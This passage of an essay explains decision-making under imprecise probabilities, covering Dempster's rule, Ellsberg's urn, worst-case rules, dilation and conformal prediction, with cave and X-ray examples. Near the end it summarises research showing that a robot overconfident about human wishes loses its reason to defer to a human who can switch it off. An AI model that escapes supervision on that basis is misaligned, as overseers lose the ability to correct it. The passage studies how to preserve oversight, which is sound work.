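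In the late 1970s, Zadeh devised an example to show that this can go badly wrong. Two doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, a concussion or a brain tumor. Bychkova, Bychkov and Lytvynchuk (2025), in *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox*, use these numbers:

| | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Second doctor | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Combined by Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 |

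A tumor is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, and it gets 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict, so the rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999 = 0.0001. The result is 1, which means a tumor is certain under the rule, though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

The result is just as worrying in a safety example. Suppose exactly one of three snow bridges is rotten, and two surveyors give reports with these numbers. The rule implies that two of the bridges are certainly sound, even though one surveyor was 99% sure that the first of these was rotten and the other was 99% sure that the second was.

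Defenders of the rule reply that the conclusion follows from the inputs, and that any mistake lies in treating the doctors as infallible. The first doctor gave concussion no chance and the second gave meningitis none, so if both are completely reliable, only a tumor is left. A Bayesian who started with equal probabilities for the three illnesses and treated the reports as independent evidence would reach the same result.

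Shafer's remedy is to discount each source by moving some of its mass to the full list of states. If each doctor is 99% reliable, the combined mass is 0.49 for meningitis, 0.49 for concussion and only about 0.015 for a tumor, with 0.005 left uncommitted. In this example, a tiny allowance for error removes the absurd result, but the agent has to know to make that allowance before it combines the reports.

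Bychkova and colleagues prefer possibility theory. They propose combining the doctors' opinions by taking the lower of the two possibilities for each illness, and report that meningitis and concussion both remain fully possible while a tumor has possibility 0.01. But their rule gives both meningitis and concussion a possibility of 0, because each doctor rules out the other's diagnosis. If the agent then rescales the results so that the highest is 1, as a possibility measure requires, a tumor again has possibility 1 and the others have 0.

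Bychkova and colleagues get their reported values by taking the higher of the two possibilities, which is sensible if the agent thinks at least one doctor is right but doesn't know which. They also recommend investigating when K is large, and this advice doesn't depend on possibility theory.

Dempster's rule can mislead even when no sources disagree. Suppose the agent knows that the chance of a pit in each square is between 0.1 and 0.3. For each square, it assigns a mass of 0.1 to a pit, 0.7 to the square being clear and 0.2 to the set containing both possibilities. It then combines the masses for the three squares and updates on the breezes.

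The breezes are possible if [2,2] may have a pit, or if it is clear and both the other squares may have one. The total mass consistent with the breezes is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.363. Of this, 0.3 is consistent with a pit in [2,2], so the plausibility of a pit there is 0.3/0.363, or about 0.83. The mass consistent with both the breezes and a clear [2,2] is 0.9 × 0.3² = 0.081, so the belief in a pit in [2,2] is 1 − 0.081/0.363, or about 0.78.

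The resulting range for a pit in [2,2] is 0.78 to 0.83, while the credal set gave 0.83 to 0.92. If p is 0.2, which the agent's information allows, the correct answer is 0.86, so the belief function makes the square look safer than it is. The rule in effect favors the chances that make the evidence most likely, and two breezes are most likely when pits are common. But when pits are common, the breezes are also more likely to come from a pair of pits in [1,3] and [3,1], which lowers the probability of a pit in [2,2].

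Smets suggested leaving the conflict in place without rescaling. In Zadeh's example, 0.9999 of the mass would then support none of the three illnesses, which may be a sign that the patient has something else.

### Hazards missing from the list

All these methods share the weakness of Savage's small worlds, because they start from a list of states. If the floor of [1,3] is a thin crust of rock over deep water, which produces no breeze or smell, none of the four representations includes the danger. Even the belief function with all its mass on the five arrangements gives a belief of 1 to the claim that one of them is true. The agent is therefore certain that its list is complete, even though it does not know which state on the list is true.

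Filomeno's rule of being more confident in larger groups of possibilities applies only when an agent knows what the possibilities are. If it doesn't, it can't count them, and he recommends suspending judgment without ranking them by confidence.

A designer can add a catch-all state for anything the list leaves out. The next table uses example weights to show how this affects a square that is safe in every listed state but may be dangerous in the catch-all.

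| Representation | Weight of the catch-all | Effect on "the square is safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Credal set | Probability from 0 to 0.05 | Lower probability falls from 1 to 0.95 |
| Belief function | Mass of 0.05 on the full list plus the catch-all | Belief falls from 1 to 0.95, plausibility stays at 1 |
| Possibility measure | Possibility 0.1 | Necessity falls from 1 to 0.9 |
| Ranking function | Rank 2 | The agent still believes it, but only to degree 2 |

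A catch-all also helps when the evidence fits nothing else. Suppose the agent feels a breeze in a square after visiting every adjacent square and finding it clear. No listed state allows this, so updating by Bayes's rule would require dividing by zero. With a catch-all, the agent can conclude that its list is incomplete and stop trusting its earlier proofs of safety.

But a catch-all is hard to use in a decision, because the agent doesn't know what each act would lead to if the catch-all were true. Wedgwood's traveler, for example, couldn't say how long the bus would take if "something else" happened. The agent also doesn't know how likely a breeze would be if something unlisted were going on, and it needs such likelihoods to update the catch-all's probability on ordinary evidence.

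Past surprises can help set the catch-all's weight. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. The estimate is the share of past observations whose kind has appeared only once. If four of 100 recorded deaths in similar caves had causes that appear only once in the records, the estimated chance that the next death will have a new cause is 4%. The method assumes that the next cave is like the earlier ones. It also requires someone else to have kept the records, because an agent that dies of a new hazard can't record it.

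## How does an agent choose when its probabilities are imprecise?

A credal set represents what an agent doesn't know about the probabilities, but the agent still has to act. If the same act is best under every distribution in the set, the agent can choose that act. Otherwise it needs a further rule, and the available rules can lead to opposite decisions about the same square of the cave.

### Ellsberg's urn

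Much of the interest in these rules comes from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), which describes choices reasonable people make that exact probabilities cannot explain. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), an urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one marble, and you choose first between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV. Suppose a winning bet pays $100.

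| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. In each case, they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know. Let r, b and y be someone's probabilities for the three colors. If they maximize expected utility, preferring I to II means r is greater than b. Preferring IV to III means b + y is greater than r + y, so b is greater than r. No probabilities satisfy both conditions.

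These choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle. Drawing a yellow marble pays nothing under both I and II, and $100 under both III and IV, so the yellow outcome should not affect the choice within either pair. Ellsberg still considered the choices deliberate and orderly, and Savage himself chose this way when Ellsberg tested him.

A credal set can explain the pattern. If the probability of blue may be anything from 0 to 2/3, the lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for bet I, 0 for bet II, 1/3 for bet III and 2/3 for bet IV. Someone who compares the lowest chances will choose I over II and IV over III.

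Suspicion is another possible explanation. If the person offering the bets controls the urn and doesn't want to pay, there will be no blue marbles when you choose between I and II, and no yellow ones when you choose between III and IV. A Bayesian who expected this would also choose I and IV. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein think people carry over a habit of suspicion from real life, where anyone who offers them a bet probably knows something they don't. Some experiments have also found the pattern to be less common than people might expect from its fame. In the cave, nobody moves the pits after seeing what the agent chooses, so the agent needs some other reason for caution.

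### Five rules and one square

Suppose the agent knows that the prior probability p of a pit in each square is between 0.1 and 0.3. As before, surviving is worth 500 points, death −1000 and leaving 0. Each act has an expected utility for each value of p.

| Act | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Enter [1,3] | +239 | −132 |
| Enter [2,2] | −876 | −740 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 |

Entering [3,1] has the same values as entering [1,3]. The next table applies five rules to these numbers.

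| Rule | The agent may choose an act if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case expected utility | Its lowest expected utility is at least as high as that of any other act | Leave |
| Weighted mix | α × its lowest expected utility + (1 − α) × its highest is at least as high as for any other act | Enter [1,3] if α is below 0.64 |
| Minimax regret | The most it can fall short of the best act, under any one distribution, is as small as possible | Enter [1,3] |
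| Maximality | No other act has a higher expected utility under every distribution | Enter [1,3] or leave |
| E-admissibility | It has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution | Enter [1,3] or leave |

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for the worst-case rule in 1989. Under this rule, the agent evaluates each act by its expected utility under the probability distribution that is worst for that act. Under maximin, the agent instead evaluates each act by its outcome in the worst state. The weighted mix of the worst and best expected utilities comes from the economist Leonid Hurwicz. The weight on the worst case, α, measures the agent's pessimism, and setting α = 1 gives the worst-case rule.

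Savage proposed minimax regret, which chooses the act with the smallest maximum regret. At p = 0.1, an agent that leaves does an expected 239 points worse than if it had entered. At p = 0.3, an agent that enters does an expected 132 points worse than if it had left. Entering has the smaller maximum regret, so the agent enters. But this result depends on measuring regret separately for each probability distribution. If the agent measured it separately for each arrangement of pits, it would leave, because entering a square with a pit scores 1,000 points less than leaving, while leaving a clear square scores only 500 points less than entering. Someone who builds an agent to minimize maximum regret therefore has to choose between these versions.

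Maximality and E-admissibility, which Peter Walley and Isaac Levi respectively defended, agree in this case but can differ when there are more than two reasonable acts. Suppose the agent could enter [1,3] on a rope. The rope turns a fatal fall into an injury but also slows the agent down, so the outcome is worth 230 points if the square is clear and −520 if it has a pit. The expected utility of roped entry runs from +99 at p = 0.1 to −86 at p = 0.3. Maximality permits roped entry because no single act is better across the whole range: roped entry beats leaving at the low end and entering without a rope at the high end. E-admissibility excludes it because it is never the best act. Whenever roped entry is worth more than 0, entering without the rope is better, and whenever it is worth less than 0, leaving is better. Excluding it may seem too strict, since the rope is a natural compromise for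 an agent that can't tell whether p is high or low.

All five rules reject [2,2], because entering [1,3] and leaving are both better for every value of p in the range. The rules can disagree about [2,2] if the agent knows less. Suppose it knows only that p is strictly between 0 and 1, and it has to enter either [1,3] or [2,2]. As p approaches 1, both squares almost certainly have pits, so the expected utility of entering either one falls toward −1000, and the worst-case rule ranks them equally. Maximality still rejects [2,2], because [1,3] is safer for every p. An agent that uses the worst-case rule should therefore first discard the acts that maximality excludes.

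Hill describes the two approaches as complementary. Few people dispute that an agent should avoid an act that is worse under every distribution in its set, but people disagree about what it should do when the distributions rank the acts differently. The agent could keep to the status quo, put off the decision, choose at random, or pick one distribution from the set for that decision. If it picks distributions, it has to do so consistently across decisions, or it may agree to a series of trades that guarantees it a loss. The worst-case rule amounts to one way of picking, in which the agent judges each act by the distribution that is worst for that act.

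### Ignorance or caution?

An agent that uses the worst-case rule with a very wide set of probabilities can be extremely timid. Hill gives the example of an urn containing black and white balls in an unknown proportion. If the probability of drawing black can be anything from 0 to 1, the agent would rather bet on black from a second urn with one black ball and 99 white ones, because a 1% chance is better than the worst case of 0 in the first urn.

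Defenders can reply that the set should represent the agent's beliefs, which may go beyond what its evidence establishes. An agent that thinks the probability of black is between 0.4 and 0.6 will prefer the unknown urn, because its worst case is 40%. But the agent could be using this narrower set because it has further reasons to believe that the urn is roughly balanced or because it is less bothered by uncertainty, and the worst-case rule does not distinguish between the two.

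This matters when one party supplies the probabilities and another bears the risk. A surveyor who reports that p is between 0.15 and 0.21 may know more than one who reports 0.1 to 0.3, or may just be bolder. A worst-case agent that relies on the first surveyor enters [1,3], because entering is worth at least 16 points under the narrower range, but the same agent leaves if it relies on the second.

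Hill and Richard Bradley favor keeping several sets of probabilities, one inside another, for different levels of confidence. An agent might be fairly confident that p is between 0.15 and 0.21 and very confident that it is between 0.1 and 0.3. It uses the narrow range for small decisions and the wide range when more is at stake. If all the payoffs were multiplied by ten, an agent with one fixed set would choose the same way as before under any of the five rules, but an agent with two sets could enter at the original payoffs and leave at the higher ones. The sets represent the agent's beliefs, and its caution is represented separately by the rule for choosing which set to use. Someone still has to decide how much confidence a given decision requires, much as someone has to set the threshold in the threshold view of belief.

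### What the worst-case rule doesn't guard against

A worst-case rule can lead an agent toward disaster, despite its name. Nate Soares gives an example in *Knightian uncertainty*. You face one of two boxes and don't know which. Each has two drawers, and you must choose A or B.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,300 (expected gain $3) | Gain $2 |
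| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,500 (expected gain $5) | Gain $10 |

Suppose you value every dollar equally and have no probability for which box it is. Both drawers do worst in Box 1, where A has an expected gain of $3 and B of $2. The worst-case rule therefore recommends drawer A, which gives you a 99% chance of losing $1,000. Most people would take drawer B, which guarantees a gain. A Bayesian would also choose B unless they gave Box 1 a probability above 5/6.

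The worst-case rule protects the agent against its ignorance of the box, and treats the 99% chance of a loss like any other known risk. Likewise, in the cave, an agent that knows p is exactly 0.2 has only one distribution to consider, so the rule is the same as maximizing expected utility. The agent enters [1,3] for an expected gain of 34 points and accepts a 31% chance of dying.

Soares concludes that caution belongs in the utilities. If losing $1,000 would hurt more than the figures reflect, the agent should use a larger number for it, and drawer A will then look bad without any special rule. Similarly, an agent that valued death at −1200 would stay out of [1,3] at p = 0.2. This seems right for known risks, and a defender of the worst-case rule can accept it, because the rule is meant for cases where the agent may not know p, not for measuring how bad a loss is.

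For that problem, Soares recommends a best guess. He objects that a worst-case agent keeps treating nature as an enemy however often it proves harmless, and so does worse than a Bayesian who plays the same games. The objection is strong for an agent that plays many games and can correct a bad guess, but weaker for one that may not survive its first game. It also assumes that the set of distributions never changes, whereas an agent can drop those that predict badly.

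### Elga's two bets

Imprecise probabilities also cause trouble when an agent makes decisions in sequence. Elga (2010) uses such a case in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* to argue that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities. In this case, an agent knows that it will be offered bet A and then bet B in quick succession, and that it will learn nothing in between about whether some proposition H is true.

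| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | +15 |
| Bet B | +15 | −10 |
| Both bets | +5 | +5 |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 |

If h is the probability of H, bet A is worth 15 − 25h and bet B is worth 25h − 10. An agent with an exact probability accepts A if h is below 0.6 and B if h is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one. But suppose its probability for H runs from 0.2 to 0.8. Each bet is then worth between −5 and +10. An agent that applies the worst-case rule to each bet separately refuses both and misses the certain gain of 5 points from accepting both. Maximality and E-admissibility also permit it to refuse both.

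Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that this calculation ignores the agent's knowledge that B is coming. What the agent gains from A depends on what it will do about B, and a worst-case agent can work backward from the second offer. If it has accepted A, then taking B guarantees 5 points and refusing B leaves it with A alone, worth −5 at worst, so it will take B. If it has refused A, it will refuse B too and end up with 0. Accepting A therefore leads to 5 points rather than 0, so the agent accepts both bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Elga has since acknowledged, in an erratum, that some rules for imprecise probabilities do forbid refusing both.

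The agent wants B only because it already holds A. This would be odd for an agent with exact probabilities, which values B the same either way because expected utilities add up. Worst cases don't add up in this way. Each bet is worth −5 at worst, but A does badly only if H is true and B does badly only if H is false, so the pair can't lose. An agent that worries about not knowing h therefore has good reason to value a second bet that offsets this uncertainty.

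Looking ahead helps less under more permissive rules, and Chandler finds that the most permissive ones still allow an agent to refuse both bets. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) think Elga asks too much, and argue that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. They also note that if his argument worked, a similar one would show that no goods of any kind are incomparable, which is hard to believe.

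A simpler remedy is to compare whole plans. Accepting both bets is better than refusing both whether or not H is true, so all five rules exclude refusing both. This works only if the agent knows in advance that it will be offered both bets. If it turns down A and is then unexpectedly offered B, it may refuse B too and miss the 5 points. But when it refused A, it could not have known that a sure gain was available.

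Elga's argument matters in practice to people who think we know too little about the far future to assign exact probabilities. Anthony DiGiovanni has defended indeterminate beliefs by arguing that any exact number would be arbitrary where the evidence doesn't favor it over nearby ones. He concludes that impartial altruism may give us no reason to prefer one action to another. A 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, cites Elga in rejecting that conclusion. But even if Elga is right about the bets, they show only that an agent with imprecise probabilities may choose badly. They aren't evidence for any particular number, so an agent that adopts one to avoid missing 5 points still has to pick it arbitrarily.

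### When looking makes things worse

Exact probabilities have another advantage. In 1967 I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that has a single probability distribution and updates it by Bayes's rule. The reason is that the agent can always ignore what it learns. Suppose it will observe one of several results e before choosing an act a. If it waits for the result and then picks the best act, it expects

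Σ P(e) × max EU(a given e),

where the maximum is over acts. If it picks one act now and sticks to it whatever it sees, the most it can expect is

max Σ P(e) × EU(a given e).

The first can't be smaller than the second, because choosing the best act for each result is at least as good as using one act for all of them.

This can fail for an agent with a credal set, because of dilation. The philosopher Roger White gives an example. Suppose you know nothing about whether a claim X is true. Someone who knows takes a fair coin and writes whichever is true, "X" or "not X", on the heads side and the other on the tails side. They paint over the coin so that you can read the words but can't tell which side is heads. Then they toss it, and it lands with "X" facing up.

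Before the toss, your probability of heads was exactly one half. Now that the coin has landed with "X" facing up, it has landed heads if X is true and tails if X is false. So your probability of heads is now the same as your probability of X, which runs from 0 to 1. If the coin had landed with "not X" facing up, your probability of heads would be the same as your probability that X is false, which also runs from 0 to 1.

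Suppose you can bet on the toss, winning 15 points on heads and losing 10 on tails. Before you see the coin, the bet's expected value is 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 2.5 points under every distribution in your set. After you see it, whichever side faces up, the expected value ranges from −10 to +15 points across the set, so you refuse the bet under the worst-case rule. Seeing the coin therefore lowers your expected winnings by 2.5 points, and you would give up as many as that to avoid looking.

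The problem could arise with any sensor whose meaning is uncertain. Suppose a walker is willing to cross a ledge that is 90% likely to be sound, and then notices a warning light that an electrician may have wired backward. If the walker has no idea how likely the backward wiring is, the ledge's probability of being sound will spread to the full range from 0% to 100%, whether the light is red or green. A walker who follows the worst-case rule will turn back either way, despite having learned nothing useful from the light.

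White thinks dilation shows that something is wrong with imprecise probabilities. He argues that if you know your range for heads will be 0 to 1 whatever you see, it should already be 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the two results leave you with different beliefs, even though the range is the same. After you see "X", the distributions that make X likely also make heads likely, and after you see "not X", they make tails likely. An agent that stores only the two ends of the range loses this difference.

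The reply explains why the range widens, but it doesn't recover the 2.5 points. The agent can recover them by choosing a policy before it looks at the coin and then keeping to it. Accepting the bet whatever the coin shows is worth 2.5 points under every distribution, while accepting only if "X" faces up is worth anything from −5 to +7.5, depending on the distribution. Under the worst-case rule, applied to policies, the agent should therefore always accept. When the coin lands, it has to accept the bet even though the bet now looks as if it could be worth −10.

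Under conditions like those of Wald's theorem, the policy with the best worst case is also optimal for some mixture of the distributions in the agent's set. An observer could therefore describe an agent that chooses this policy as a Bayesian with a pessimistic prior. The agent differs from an ordinary Bayesian only in how it finds this prior, which depends on the payoffs and so may change from one problem to the next.

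### Can a cautious agent ever act?

Critics, including the philosopher Jon Williamson, object that an agent with imprecise probabilities will end up doing nothing when its decision rule leaves acts incomparable, because it then has no basis for choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this incomparability as the point of the theory, because sometimes the evidence doesn't favor either act. This is a fair defense of the agent's beliefs, but an agent standing in [1,2] must do something, so maximality and E-admissibility need a tiebreaker, such as leaving whenever leaving is permitted.

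The objection is more serious for the worst-case rule, which gives an answer that may always be the same. If p can be anything strictly between 0 and 1, entering [1,3] is worth close to −1000 in the worst case, so the agent will leave even if surviving would earn it a million points. If its set contains every possible distribution over p, it also can't learn from other caves, so it will never enter any square that might have a pit.

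The worst-case rule keeps an agent inactive only if the set contains a distribution that makes acting look much worse than waiting. A distribution that makes every act look equally bad doesn't have this effect. For example, if one distribution makes it certain that the roof will fall in and kill the agent whatever it does, entering and leaving tie, as they did under maximin. If the agent instead gives a falling roof a probability of 5%, this lowers the value of every act by the same amount and has little effect on its choice. Waiting can also be the dangerous option. A drone with a failing battery can't stay in the air, so under the worst-case rule it would land.

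One solution is to limit the weight given to the worst possibilities. Suppose the agent is 95% confident that the probability of a pit in [1,3] is at most 0.25, and in the remaining 5% of cases the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The worst-case probability of a pit is then 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.29, and entering is worth at least 69 points. The agent enters as long as the cases where it knows nothing have a total weight below 1/9.

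An agent can also take the worst case over only the hypotheses that have predicted well. In 2020 Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter described an idealized learning agent, which they called pessimistic, that does this. It ranks its hypotheses about the world by their probability given the evidence, keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, and picks the act with the best worst case among them. When that worst case is bad, it can hand the decision to a human mentor. They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to cause an unprecedented event, and that it eventually does at least as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. The proofs allow the agent unlimited computing power. They also assume that the truth is among its hypotheses, so the design doesn't solve the problem of hazards that its hypotheses leave out.

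A simplified version in the cave shows how evidence can free such an agent. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to three hypotheses, that p is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. The two breezes are evidence of many pits, so they raise the probability that p is 0.5 to 65%. An agent that keeps enough hypotheses to cover 90% of the probability has to keep all three, and entering [1,3] is worth −400 in the worst case. Now suppose it has also examined ten squares in a similar cave and found one pit.

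| Hypothesis | Probability after the breezes | Probability with the other cave as well | Value of entering [1,3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 11% | 38% | +239 |
| p = 0.2 | 24% | 56% | +34 |
| p = 0.5 | 65% | 6% | −400 |

The first two hypotheses now cover about 94% of the probability, so the agent drops the third and enters, with a worst-case value of +34. If it had to cover 99%, it would keep the third hypothesis and stay out. The required share, which the designer chooses, therefore determines how much evidence the agent needs before it enters. When it enters here, it still gives about 6% probability to a hypothesis under which it is more likely to die than survive.

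Asking for help can make the choice easier. Suppose a guide who knows where the pits are will tell the agent whether [1,3] has one, for 100 points. The agent then enters only if the square is clear, so asking is worth 500(1 − q) − 100 points, where q is the probability of a pit. This is between 189 and 313 points for p between 0.1 and 0.3. If the guide is reliable, asking is better than entering blindly or leaving for every p in the range, so all five rules recommend it despite the imprecise probabilities.

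Human mistakes can weaken an agent's reason to ask for guidance. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a robot that can act at once, do nothing, or defer to a human, who then either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot tries to do what the human wants, which it must learn from the human's choices. The paper proves that if the human is fully rational, the robot will always remain under human supervision. If the human sometimes errs, the robot will always remain under supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about what the human wants. A robot that treats its single best prediction as correct has no reason to ask someone who may be less accurate.

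Benavoli and colleagues also consider humans who can't compare the options. People who train language models often have to pick the better of two answers, with no option to say they can't compare them. If they can't, they may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. The robot interprets this inconsistency as error, so it has less reason to defer to the human's judgment. The researchers propose letting people leave options unranked, so that the robot can tell when a human is undecided rather than careless.

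## When is a set of likely outcomes enough for a cautious agent?

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent drops its least probable hypotheses and prepares for the worst case among those that remain. Some machine-learning systems allow a similar shortcut for outcomes. They give the agent a prediction set, a set of outcomes built to contain the true one with a stated probability, instead of a probability for every outcome. The agent then applies maximin to this set rather than to every open state.

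Whether the agent loses anything by giving up probabilities depends on its goal. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, proved that a well-chosen set of likely outcomes is enough for an agent that cares about the utility it will get with high probability. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, gives a shorter version of the proof and contrasts this agent with one that maximizes average utility and so needs the full probability distribution.

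### Coverage and value at risk

The coverage of a prediction set is the probability that it contains the true outcome. If the agent tolerates a risk of α, the set needs a coverage of at least 1 − α. The value at risk of an act is the highest utility that the act reaches with at least that probability:

VaR(act) = the largest v for which P(u(act) ≥ v) ≥ 1 − α.

Value at risk here measures utility, so a higher figure is better, unlike in finance, where it usually measures a loss.

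Kiyani and colleagues tested their method on chest X-rays, using a table of utilities for four conditions and four acts. The second column contains made-up probabilities for one patient who is probably healthy.

| Condition | Probability | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Further tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.90 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| COVID-19 | 0.06 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Pneumonia | 0.03 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
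| Lung opacity | 0.01 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

These give each act an expected utility and a value at risk.

| Act | Expected utility | Value at risk, α = 5% | Value at risk, α = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 9.01 | 0 | 10 |
| Antibiotics | 2.32 | 2 | 2 |
| Quarantine | 2.53 | 2 | 2 |
| Further tests | 4.39 | 4 | 4 |

A doctor maximizing expected utility sends the patient home. A doctor maximizing value at risk at the 5% level orders tests, because sending the patient home yields a utility of 10 only 90% of the time and could yield 0. At the 15% level, a 90% chance of 10 is enough, so this doctor sends the patient home too.

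Prediction sets lead to the same choices. The smallest set with at least 95% coverage is {normal, COVID-19}, which has 96%. Over this set, the worst outcome is worth 0 for no action, 2 for antibiotics, 2 for quarantine and 4 for tests, so maximin recommends tests. At the 15% level, {normal} alone has enough coverage, and maximin recommends no action.

The set {normal, COVID-19} doesn't contain enough information for a doctor who maximizes expected utility. If these were the only possible conditions, taking no action would be best until COVID-19 was about 43% likely. The doctor would therefore need to know whether its probability was 6% or 60%, but the set is the same in both cases. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticize prediction sets in general as an aid for human experts because the sets don't indicate how credible each member is.

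### Why the set is enough

The proof has two directions. For the first, suppose a set has coverage of at least 1 − α, and the agent picks the act with the highest worst-case payoff over the set, m. The act earns at least m whenever the true state is in the set, so it earns at least m with probability at least 1 − α. Its value at risk is therefore at least m.

For the other direction, let v be the highest value at risk of any act. An act that attains it earns at least v in a set of states whose total probability is at least 1 − α, by the definition of value at risk, so the set of all such states has enough coverage. The act's worst case over this set is at least v, so the maximin act's worst case is also at least v. By the first direction, the maximin act's value at risk is then at least v, and no act has a higher one.

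At the 15% level, this recipe gives {normal}. At the 5% level, it gives all four conditions, because tests have a payoff of at least 4 in each. The smaller set {normal, COVID-19} works equally well, and maximin over every open state would too.

A set can have enough coverage and still be a poor choice. At the 15% level, both {normal} and {normal, COVID-19} have enough coverage, but {normal} leads to a guarantee of 10, while {normal, COVID-19} leads to tests and a guarantee of 4. The recipe for finding the best set uses the probabilities and utilities of every state, and it has to identify the best act first. The theorem therefore shows that one system can use probabilities to choose the set and then pass on only a list of states, but it doesn't show that a cautious agent can avoid probabilities altogether. The list is made for a particular decision, so a hospital manager planning how many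 isolation rooms to keep might need a different one.

An agent can still use maximin on a set it receives without knowing how the set was built. Kiyani and colleagues proved that, if α is below one half, no other rule gives a better guarantee against every distribution that fits the stated coverage. The true state could be the worst one in the set, as with maximin over every open state.

### Building sets from past cases

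In practice, nobody knows the true probabilities. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, builds prediction sets from a model's estimates and corrects them using past cases. The common version described by Hullman and colleagues works as follows:

1. Set aside some cases with known answers that the model didn't see in training.
2. Give each case a score for how badly the model did on it, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
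3. Sort the n scores and take as a threshold the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new case, score every possible answer in the same way, and put those at or below the threshold in the set.

Suppose there are 99 past cases and α is 5%. The threshold is the 95th smallest score, say 0.95. For the patient above, normal scores 0.10, COVID-19 scores 0.94, pneumonia 0.97 and lung opacity 0.99, so the set is {normal, COVID-19}.

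The method assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new case's true score is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, so it has a 95% chance of being in the first 95. The sets keep the stated coverage even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, but a poor model produces larger, less useful sets.

Low risk levels require many past cases. With fewer than 19 cases, the method can't exclude any answer at the 5% level. An agent that tolerates only a 1 in 1,000 risk, as it might if a mistake would kill it, needs at least 999 cases before it can exclude any answer.

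### Risk-Averse Calibration

Ordinary conformal prediction doesn't use the agent's utilities, so its sets may include outcomes that make the agent needlessly cautious. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, uses them to build sets suited to the decision.

The algorithm assigns each case a guaranteed utility and tries to maximize the average guarantee, while allowing the agent to fall short of a case's guarantee in at most a share α of cases. It can therefore give some cases more coverage than others. Suppose half of all patients are like the one above, and the other half are equally likely to be healthy or to have COVID-19.

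| Patient | Guarantee of 10 | Guarantee of 4, with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Probably healthy | 90% coverage | 100% coverage |
| Healthy or COVID-19, equally likely | 50% coverage | 100% coverage |

Moving to full coverage lowers the guarantee by 6 points for either patient, but it raises coverage by 50 percentage points for the uncertain patient and only 10 for the other. If the doctor tests the uncertain patients and sends the others home, average coverage is 95% and the average guarantee is 7. If every patient had to have 95% coverage, the doctor would have to test everyone, and the guarantee would be 4.

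Kiyani and colleagues showed that a single number, β, is enough to make this trade-off across all cases. It acts as a price for coverage. For each case, the algorithm picks the coverage level that maximizes

guarantee + β × coverage.

In the example, the uncertain patient gets full coverage when β is above 12, and the probably healthy patient gets it when β is above 60. The complete procedure for a new case is:

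1. Use the model's probabilities to find, for each case and coverage level, the act with the highest guarantee.
2. For a given β, choose each case's coverage level, and form the set of answers for which the chosen act earns at least its guarantee.
3. Assume for the moment that a particular answer is correct for the new case. Find the smallest β at which the sets contain the correct answer in at least a share 1 − α of all the cases, old and new.
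4. Keep the assumed answer if it is in the new case's set at this β.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every possible answer, then apply maximin to the answers kept.

As with ordinary conformal prediction, the coverage holds for any model, provided the cases are exchangeable. The guarantees approach the best possible only if the model's probabilities are close to the true ones.

### The X-ray experiment

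Kiyani and colleagues used a public database of chest X-rays labeled with the four conditions. They trained an image classifier, Inception-v3, on 70% of the images, used 10% for calibration and tested on the remaining 20%. They compared Risk-Averse Calibration against maximin applied to three other kinds of conformal set, and against a policy that maximized expected utility after adjusting the classifier's probabilities to match observed frequencies.

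The expected-utility policy had the highest average utility but took no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. Risk-Averse Calibration at a 2% risk level cut this share to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. Risk-Averse Calibration also gave higher guarantees and higher average utility than the other conformal methods at every risk level.

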